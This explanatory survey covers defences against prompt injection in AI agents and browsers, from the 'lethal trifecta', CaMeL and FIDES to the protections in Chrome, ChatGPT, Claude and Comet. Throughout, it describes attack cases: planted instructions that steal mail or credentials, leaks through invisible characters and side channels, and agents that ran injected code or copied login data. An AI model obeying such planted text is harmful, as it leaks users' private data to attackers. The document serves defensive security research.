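An attacker plants an instruction in untrusted content, and the assistant fetches private data and sends it out. The theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of three things: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, or a way to send data out. The last can be hard to spot, because loading an image or offering a link is enough. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw since April 2023. The vendors had fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data got out, so the models remained as easy to deceive as before. He warned that vendors can't do this for users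 who combine tools from different suppliers, since tools that are safe separately may supply all three things together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of these three things: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, either by a person or through some other reliable check. Meta's last item is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting files, so the rule covers damage as well as data theft.

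Meta's example is a mail assistant that receives a spam email with instructions to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property blocks the theft, but each removal has a drawback.

| Property removed | Change to the mail assistant | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It can't help with anyone else's mail |
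| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | It can't help with the user's own mail |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a draft after the user has checked it | The user has to check drafts or write to new people unaided |

Most people would probably choose the last option, limiting the recipients, because it keeps the assistant useful for reading mail. But this prevents only theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked assistant could still email the user's coworker and ask them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

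An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. Meta describes one that browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Cline's bug-sorting bot, which read strangers' reports and could be used to reach publishing credentials, had all three at once.

### Two models with different powers

The Rule of Two treats an assistant as a single unit, so reading one stranger's email restricts everything else it does in that session. Dividing the assistant into parts lets it do more. Willison (2023) proposed such a division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, about three weeks after MIT Technology Review's article. He wanted an assistant that could handle requests like adding the action items from Julia's latest email to his to-do list.

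In his pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads the email. A quarantined model with no tools reads it instead. An ordinary program called the orchestrator stores the quarantined model's list of action items under a name, such as `$VAR`, and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then issue a call to add `$VAR` to the to-do list, and the orchestrator inserts the real text when it carries out the call.

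Suppose Julia's email contains a planted order to delete all the user's mail. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't delete anything. At worst, it writes the order into its list of action items, and the orchestrator adds that to the to-do list as text.

The attacker can still influence the contents of `$VAR`, which matters when the privileged model uses them to decide where to send something. If `$VAR` holds an email address, an attacker who controls it can choose the recipient. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in his pattern and welcomed CaMeL, a new system that addressed it.

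### How CaMeL tracks the origin of data

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. A capability here is a record attached to a piece of data that shows where it came from and who may read it. Willison explains the system with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". If the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

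1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a program, in a restricted version of Python, that will get the notes, find the document's name and Bob's address in them, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address.
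4. The interpreter records that both came from the notes. When it fetches the document, it also records who may read it.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. It then sends the document, refuses, or asks the user to confirm.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. An added instruction to forward the whole inbox would have no effect, because the program has no step for doing that. But if the attacker replaced Bob's address with their own, the simple dual-model pattern would send them the document, since sending it is part of the plan. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the address came from and who may read the document. The policy can therefore block the email because the address came from notes other people can edit and its owner isn't a permitted reader, even though the second model was deceived.

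The policies are short pieces of code. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that lets the assistant create a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted. Neither model can change such a rule, however persuasive the planted text is.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the models read about 2.8 times as many tokens and wrote about 2.7 times as many, so the assistant would cost nearly three times as much to run at the same price per token.

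### FIDES and the cost of strict labels

Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and uses ordinary software to stop the data from going where it isn't allowed. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, while CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program at the start.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

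FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows an action with consequences only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to take it. Another allows the assistant to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

These policies would severely limit an ordinary agent, because a single email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables, much as Willison's orchestrator does. FIDES hides only the parts that would change the conversation's label, so the planning model still receives everything else.

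For some tasks, the planning model needs information about the hidden text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The planning model queries a quarantined model to check for a request, and software restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it.

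A planted instruction could therefore make the assistant add a false meeting or miss a real one, but it couldn't make it forward the user's mail. Even a yes or no based on a stranger's email is untrusted, so the developer has to accept the risk of letting a stranger influence this one choice.

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

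| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50 per cent and the ordinary agent about 42 per cent. But the ordinary agent without checks averaged 84 per cent, so a company that replaced an unprotected agent with FIDES would have seen its task completion rate fall by about 34 percentage points.

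Some of that loss came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it acts, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. The rest was mostly deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent when it ran without checks, but never against any design that ran with them. The team excluded a few results that AgentDojo had scored as successes, partly because the policy allowed those actions or the attack had changed only some text. The result therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but not that the attacks had no effect.

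The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. The team labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a real developer has no list of future attacks. The version they tested left out the restriction to fixed answers such as "yes" or "no", so the results don't show how well that restriction works.

### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

CaMeL and FIDES are meant for assistants that handle many kinds of requests. An agent with a narrower job may not need such an elaborate design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including Willison's, and classify CaMeL under the one they call "code-then-execute".

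| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Requests that aren't on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned email | Changing the plan after reading something |
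| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document wrongly classified | Tasks that don't divide up in this way |
| Dual model | The model with tools never sees untrusted text | Distort text the other model writes | Plans that depend on the hidden text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside data | Distort text the program passes on | Steps the model didn't foresee |
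| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the answer, if it is in the retrieved data | Details in the user's wording |

An agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department could use map-reduce. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could trick that model and be sent to accounts, but its author could achieve the same thing by submitting a fake invoice. The file can't make the agent open other documents or send them elsewhere.

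A short list of permitted tools does not by itself prevent harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. A planted instruction could still have the assistant use these harmless-looking commands to find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. The software also has to restrict which files the assistant may move and where it may put them.

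The team thought a mail and calendar assistant would lose little by committing to a plan in advance, because a stranger's text should rarely determine which actions it takes. But suppose the user asks it to find whatever information an email's sender wants and send it in a reply. The email could contain a hidden instruction to look up extra confidential material and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The assistant would still be following its plan, and a user who carefully checked the draft might see nothing wrong.

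Labels that list permitted readers could stop this leak, but they would also block the honest reply if the sender wasn't already allowed to read the information. Someone would then have to approve releasing the information, and the software can't determine whether the sender has a good reason for asking.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that fixed plans are too brittle for many jobs. If a program fails because an online service has changed or some software is missing, the agent needs a new plan. An agent fixing a bug can't know at the start which files it will have to read or edit, so its permissions may need to change too. But if the agent bases new plans and permissions on what it has read, an attacker has a chance to influence them.

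They think a language model will sometimes have to judge whether such a change is safe. To make that model harder to deceive, they would give it only a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw email or web page. It would then need to resist attacks in only one narrow task.

The standard tests barely measure this problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points may therefore be much larger in less predictable work.

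In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep an agent flexible without showing it untrusted text. Their main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the full result and returns only the values the main agent asked for, in a fixed format. Other software rejects anything that doesn't fit the format. The main agent can use the values to choose its next step, but it never receives the full email or web page.

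This also limits how long planted text can affect the agent. An ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its input, so an instruction it reads early has several chances to work. In tasks with four tool calls, the researchers found that attacks in the first result succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.4 per cent for those in the second and 5.9 per cent for those in the third.

Separating the workers reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19 per cent, and additional checks reduced it to 0.78 per cent. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 64.4 per cent of tasks with the defence and 63.5 per cent without it. Wen and colleagues think that shorter inputs help because irrelevant text distracts the model. Protection therefore doesn't always make an agent less useful, although AgentDojo has few of the unpredictable tasks that would test this properly. The format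 check can ensure that a worker returns an email address, but not that the address belongs to Bob.

### Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker

Filters and trained models looked strong when tested against fixed attacks, but weaker when Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each defence. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that most of the evidence for designs like CaMeL also came from fixed attacks. They tested one such design, Progent, against an attack made for it.

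Progent enforces least privilege by checking every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as the agent learns more, while ordinary software enforces them. The model that writes the rules is the obvious weak point because it reads text from outside. The researchers' adaptive attack tried to get this model to permit a malicious action by describing it as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

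The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. The table shows averages over three runs.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
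| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

On average, the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This is a good sign, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording meant to persuade the model writing the rules also made the agent less likely to obey. They used one handwritten template, which is a much weaker test than the one by Nasr and colleagues. The results on the office tasks aren't evidence for or against Progent, because the small model ignored the attacks even without a defence.

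With the defence, the agent also completed far fewer tasks, and the system made about 15 times as many language model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds similar security tools, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

Still, these designs probably resist adaptive attacks better than filters do. An attacker can beat a filter by finding wording it doesn't recognise. But if ordinary software blocks the assistant from sending a document to a stranger, rewording the attack doesn't help. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, or get the rules changed. Nobody has yet shown how hard that is for a skilled attacker with plenty of time.

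### Checking sources and destinations

Two designs published since that test try to allow more legitimate work without relying on a model to judge suspicious text. Both focus on the details that determine where an action takes effect, such as the recipient of a payment.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, published the first of these in August. The agent is free to choose its steps, but each sensitive detail has to come from an approved source:

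1. Before the task begins, a model reads the user's request and other trusted information, and decides which sources may supply each detail.
2. While the agent works, ordinary software labels the text it reads by origin. It relies on evidence that an email's author can't fake, such as a verified sender address.
3. Before an action that changes something or sends data out, ordinary software checks that each sensitive detail appears in an approved source.

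The approved sources can be the user's request, a sender or other source named in it, or protected records such as past transactions. If the user asks the assistant to do what Alice's email says, it can use an account number from Alice's verified email, but not from an email that merely claims to be hers. The accounts clerk likewise checks a refund claim against a record that the claimant can't edit. This protection still depends on Alice being careful, because an account number she had copied from a scam would also pass.

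The team used AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often need information that they find only during the task. Against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o mini, 49.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.3 per cent against ROPE. When nobody was attacking, the undefended agent completed 46.7 per cent of tasks, ROPE completed 36.7 per cent, and Progent completed only 6.7 per cent. Progent's result supports Xiang's argument that AgentDojo doesn't show how much rigid rules reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete.

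*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) followed in November with a design that mainly checks the destination of an action. Mail software stores the sender's address in a separate field from the body of the message, and banking software does the same with a payee's account. SPILLWAY normally allows an action if its destination is in the user's request or in one of these fields. It refuses an address that appears only in the body of an email, unless a fixed rule or a second check by a model permits it. Other software removes text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it.

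Against SPILLWAY, no attack using AgentDojo's standard wording redirected an action, across three models and four environments. But one of SPILLWAY's rules for removing text targets the markers in that wording, so the result is weaker evidence that it would stop other attacks. Attacks written by a specially trained model succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on average, but the model wrote them in advance and couldn't revise them in response to SPILLWAY.

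Lim and colleagues also compared their design, SPILLWAY, with ROPE in seven environments. SPILLWAY blocked every attack that counted in the comparison and completed more tasks than ROPE in all seven, while ROPE let some attacks through in three. SPILLWAY needed less than one extra model call per task, compared with two to 14 for Progent and two other defences. A rival's tests can expose weaknesses that the original designers missed, but Lim's team was testing its own design and set the rules for which attacks counted.

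The table lists the designs with comparable figures. Task completion was measured without an attack for FIDES, AgentSys and ROPE, and under attack for Progent.

| Design | Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with the defence | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | None of the kind it covers | 77% | 84% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None that broke the policy | 50% | 84% |
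| AgentSys | AgentDojo | 0.78% | 64% | 64% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 27% | 45% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 37% | 47% |

The rows show that several different methods can achieve low attack rates, but the agents lost anywhere from none to more than a third of the tasks they could do before. The teams used different models and tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the designs. Most of the tests used models that are now old or small. The o1 results suggest that newer models would work better under the restrictions, but the restrictions would still rule out some tasks.

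### Harm that the limits allow

The biggest gap is in what the assistant tells its user. If someone asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can contain an instruction that makes the summary empty or false. The software doesn't block this because the assistant takes no forbidden action. The user may then do the harm themselves, for example by paying a bill that the summary describes as urgent. CaMeL explicitly excludes this kind of attack, and ROPE and SPILLWAY don't cover it either.

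An attacker can also influence a choice among permitted actions. A user who wants a hotel has to let the assistant book one, and a hotel's description might contain an instruction to choose that hotel or its most expensive suite. SPILLWAY deals with part of this problem. If the user asks for the cheapest room, ordinary software can compare the listed prices and refuse any other booking, but it can't check a request for somewhere charming in the same way.

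Private information can leak without anyone sending it directly. Suppose a program opens one website if a confidential document mentions a merger and another if it doesn't. Someone who runs both sites can tell whether the document mentions a merger by seeing which site gets a visit. Security engineers call this a side channel. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

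FIDES has the same limitation. Costa and colleagues prove that its checks stop secret data from flowing directly to places where an outsider could see it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the order or timing of the assistant's actions. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the assistant had read something secret. These leaks are usually small, so they are a poor way to steal an inbox but could reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

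All the guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. Narisetty and colleagues note that one deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. These systems also generally trust whatever the user enters, so an attacker can try to get the user to paste malicious text. The "Summarize with AI" buttons exploited a similar gap.

Most of these designs leave the decision to the user when the software can't make it. That works if the requests are clear and rare, but people who get many a day start approving everything. Someone using a smartwatch or a voice assistant can also hardly inspect a long email before it goes out. Some decisions are hard even for a careful person. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads online advice to install a software package that seems relevant but is malicious. Programmers often follow such advice without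 checking it, so asking a programmer for approval may not prevent the attack.

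## How do the protections in current products hold up?

Current AI products have protections that stop many attacks, but researchers got past several of them in 2026. Companies fully fixed some of the flaws, mostly those in ordinary software, but the fixes were less reliable when an attack had manipulated the model itself. The strictest setting available to most people is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which is off by default and disables many of ChatGPT's agent features.

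### Chrome's checks on its agent

Google has built an agent that runs on its Gemini model into the Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explained how the company tries to limit the damage when a web page deceives it. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt:

1. A planning model reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding the shirt to the basket.
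2. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the text of the page.
3. If the planning model wants to open another website, a further check decides whether that site is relevant to the task.
4. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase.

If the critic rejects an action, the planning model tries something else, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

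Google took part of this idea from the dual-model pattern and CaMeL, but in those designs the planning model never reads untrusted text. Chrome's planning model reads web pages directly, so the critic has to catch its mistakes. Planted text can't reach the critic directly. But the critic is also a language model making a judgement, and a deceived planning model might propose an action that looks reasonable, such as booking a more expensive hotel.

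The check on websites extends an older protection. Since the 1990s, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's pages. This prevents a malicious page in one tab from reading the bank account open in the next. An agent has to cross that boundary to be useful, such as when it copies ingredients from a recipe site into a supermarket basket. Google's design gives the agent two lists for each task, one of sites it may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Data can move only to sites on the second list, and Chrome can withhold content from sites on neither list, including adverts embedded in a page.

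The first version tracked only the second list. Google restated the design for business customers on 4 August 2026, according to Cybersecurity360, which classed the site limits as deterministic but not the critic. Deterministic means that ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time. That description is only partly right, because software enforces the list but a variant of the critic, which is a model, decides whether to add a new site to it.

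Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals. The agent must also ask before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to" pause, since recognising such an action partly depends on a model. A classifier scans each page for injections and can block actions based on what it finds.

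### ChatGPT's link check

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software limits how much any one customer can get. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like an ordinary work email about restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI says that filters don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie.

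The company therefore also limits how data can leave, particularly in link addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that indexes public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. Before ChatGPT opens a link automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the index. An address in the index is unlikely to contain anything private about the user. If the address isn't there, ChatGPT looks for another source, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to open the link.

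A list of trusted websites would be weaker than the link check, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. But the link check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or rule out side channels. It also covers Atlas, OpenAI's own browser. In Atlas's agent mode, ChatGPT can click and type on web pages as the user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

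### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a stricter option in February for organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers. The company extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode removes most of the ways an attacker could get ChatGPT to send data out, rather than trying to recognise attacks. The details below come from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page.

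| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Agent mode and deep research | Off |
| Images from the web | May not appear, though image uploads and image generation still work |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can upload files themselves |
| Programs that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas workspace | No network access |
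| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Memory, file uploads, sharing and use of chats for training | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Unchanged |

An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that its protections stop all data leaks, because data may still get out through enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

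Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because it targets the third part of his "lethal trifecta", the ability to send data out, with software that planted text can't override. He also pointed out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI says the mode is "not necessary for most users" and is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams. But OpenAI also labels some features "Elevated Risk" because the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address their dangers.

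### Permissions in Claude, Copilot and Comet

Anthropic and Microsoft gave their browser assistants nearly opposite permissions. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined both assistants in January and February. Claude for Chrome could act on web pages and run its own code in them, but it needed the user's permission to read other tabs. Anthropic also blocked it from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser could read every open tab without asking, but it couldn't click or type on a page.

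Microsoft's choice gives an attacker fewer ways to use the assistant, since a manipulated Copilot couldn't send data out by filling in a form. But it also rules out much of what people want from an agent. Anthropic's choice keeps those abilities and relies more on the user. Someone who wants fewer interruptions can let Claude act without asking, though a warning then labels the setting "HIGH RISK".

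*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features that developers document, reports that Perplexity's browser, Comet, works on its own once a task has started, whereas ChatGPT's agent asks the user for approval before sensitive operations. The survey found no documented testing of Comet by outsiders.

| Protection | Product | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, site limits, confirmations and page scanning | Chrome with Gemini | On |
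| Link check | ChatGPT | On |
| Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT | Off |
| Block on some sensitive sites | Claude for Chrome | On |
| Permission before acting | Claude for Chrome | On, but users can turn it off |
| Permission before reading other tabs | Claude for Chrome | On |
| Permission before reading other tabs | Copilot in Edge | None in early 2026 |
| Approval during a task | Comet | None |

### Can one website use the agent to rob another?

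Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested whether the agents in seven AI browsers respected the same-origin policy. They built harmless websites, some with another site's page embedded, and gave each agent the same tasks. Atlas appears twice in the table because its agent mode behaved differently.

| Browser | Read an embedded page from another site | Typed on a page when the user asked | Read a hidden password |
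|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after permission to switch modes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

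An agent that can both read another site's content and type on a page can carry data between them. In Atlas's agent mode, the researchers got a web page to steal content from a different site embedded in it. They also got an embedded site to steal content from the page around it, which is more worrying because an advert on a webmail page could take the user's messages this way. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the abilities needed for the same theft, but the researchers had no working injection for them, and their models refused the one simple attempt.

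OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That objection is partly fair, because in the simple attempt the user had asked the agent to do what the page instructed. But the study examined what happens after an injection succeeds. In all four browsers, a barrier that software had enforced for decades now depended on the model refusing to follow the page's instructions.

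Agents can also mix up websites without any injection. Several of the assistants combined information from different sites in their saved chats. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent might remember a phone number from a fake banking site and later give it to the user as the bank's real number.

These results are from early 2026, although Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* brought them to more readers only in July. Google was still adjusting its site limits during the tests, so Chrome may do better now. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, according to the University of Washington. Microsoft's browser did fairly well, but so did Firefox and Brave, which also restricted their agents tightly. Firefox's assistant, which received only a page's text and only after the user clicked a button, was the least risky and the most limited.

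Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes working attacks that steal data. It doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) concludes that the browser's existing enforcement can't stop data from moving through an agent without authorisation. Both Trail of Bits and Google want to extend the same-origin policy to cover agents, which seems achievable because the browser already knows which site each piece of content came from.

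### Tests by security vendors

Companies that sell security products ran the other main tests. They have a commercial interest in finding alarming results, although the makers of the tested products confirmed some of the faults by fixing them.

LayerX tested six AI browsers and extensions in a staged attack that misled the models about their situation. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that all six copied login credentials from a harmless test file in the user's work account and sent them to the attacker. None of the agents recognised the theft as a breach of its rules. The result shows that one attack could work on all six products, but it does not show how often the attack would succeed.

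Check Point bypassed Lockdown Mode through a flaw in the window where ChatGPT previews web pages it has written. The victim first had to chat with a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had made. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains that in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app, the user's messages could then go to the attacker without a click or any visible sign. The attacker could also show a fake login page or a fake update containing malware, which the user would have had to download. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* mentions access to the "entire chat history" in its headline, which goes further than Clubic's account of messages sent to the attacker's custom version.

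Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent, through its connection to Gmail. Manus had flagged a simpler planted instruction. But TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that a disguised instruction made Manus run the researchers' harmless code on a server, and that Manus warned the user only afterwards.

| Tester | Product | What the attack reached | Main fault | Repaired? |
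|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX | ChatGPT Atlas | Login credentials | Model | Yes, according to LayerX |
| LayerX | Claude's browser extension | Login credentials | Model | Anthropic tried, but LayerX says the patch failed |
| LayerX | Comet | Login credentials | Model | No, Perplexity closed the report |
| LayerX | Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | Login credentials | Model | No response |
| Check Point | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Messages in a conversation | Software | Yes, on 18 September 2026 |
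| Salt Labs | Manus | Ability to run code on a server | Model and software | Yes |

### Which repairs last?

The Lockdown Mode fault was an ordinary programming mistake, and OpenAI fixed it by removing two permissions that the preview window didn't need. Check Point repeated the test and confirmed that its method no longer worked. An attacker can't restore those permissions by rewording the planted text, so the fix should last unless a later software change undoes it.

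Repairs to a model are less likely to last. OpenAI's fix for Atlas may stop LayerX's attack and close variants, but a different story could still deceive the model. Limits in software would help more here because they don't require the model to detect the deception. LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading anything from an account the user is logged into, and that users be able to restrict what an agent can access.

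The Manus attack depended on faults in both the model and the software. The model treated part of an email as code to run, and the software ran it before the security check had finished. Software that never runs code from an email would stop this attack even if the model failed in the same way.

Even when repairs last, new features bring new software faults. Check Point found two more in ChatGPT in 2026. One was a hidden connection to the public internet from the sealed environment where ChatGPT runs code. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) says the connection could have leaked a user's messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI closed it on 20 February and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it.

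The other was a hidden channel between the accounts of different users. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an attacker's session could get a victim's ChatGPT to fetch information from the victim's Gmail and pass it on. The attacker didn't need the victim's password, because ChatGPT used permissions the victim had already granted. The victim's conversation still looked normal.

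### Do people read what they approve?

Most of these products ask the user when the software can't decide, which helps only if people read the request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that they reliably do. They cite studies from 2007 to 2010, including some on browsers' phishing warnings and Windows' requests for extra permissions, which found that people often miss or ignore warnings. Frequent requests also cause fatigue, so people become less careful. These studies long predate AI agents, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner give no figure for how often an agent's user approves something unread.

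Having the agent ask the user for confirmation before acting still has some value. In their own tests, this often stopped simple injections. A user who has asked only for a summary has a good chance of noticing a request to send a form.

The most obvious way to reduce fatigue is to ask users less often. OpenAI says a strict list of approved sites would produce many false alarms and train people to click through them, which is a reason it checks links against the index instead. ChatGPT can then open most ordinary pages without a warning. Chrome similarly asks only about sensitive sites and consequential actions.

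Approval requests can also be more informative. When ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to an outsider, it can show the user exactly what it will send, which is easier to judge than a general question about whether to continue. Chrome sometimes leaves the last step to the user, such as pressing the pay button. This takes more effort than approving a pop-up, and the user will probably see the price and the shop's name first. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a comparison showing how much these changes help.

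Another approach is to predict how the user would answer a permission request. In a May 2026 study listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked people about permission decisions, identified what influenced those decisions, and trained a model to predict them. An agent could then handle routine permissions without asking. But the predictions will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker could look for a request that the system would approve but the user would refuse.

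Some protections also come too late. Manus gave an accurate warning, but only after the code had run. Confirmation before sending is too late for a user who didn't want the agent to open a private file at all.

### How close products come to the strongest designs

None of these products tracks the origin of each piece of data as thoroughly as CaMeL or FIDES does. Chrome's overall structure comes closest, because it has a critic that can't read the page and it limits where data may go. But those limits apply to whole websites. If a planted review on a permitted shopping site gets the agent to change the delivery address, the limits alone wouldn't catch it, because the agent is allowed to type on that site. ROPE would check whether the address came from a source the user had approved.

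ChatGPT's link check gives firmer protection against one leak, the copying of private data into a web address. Lockdown Mode goes further and resembles Meta's Rule of Two, since it lets ChatGPT read private and untrusted material but removes most of its ways to communicate. This protects strongly against data theft when the software works as intended, but it is much less selective than CaMeL, which can allow an email to one person and block the same email to another.

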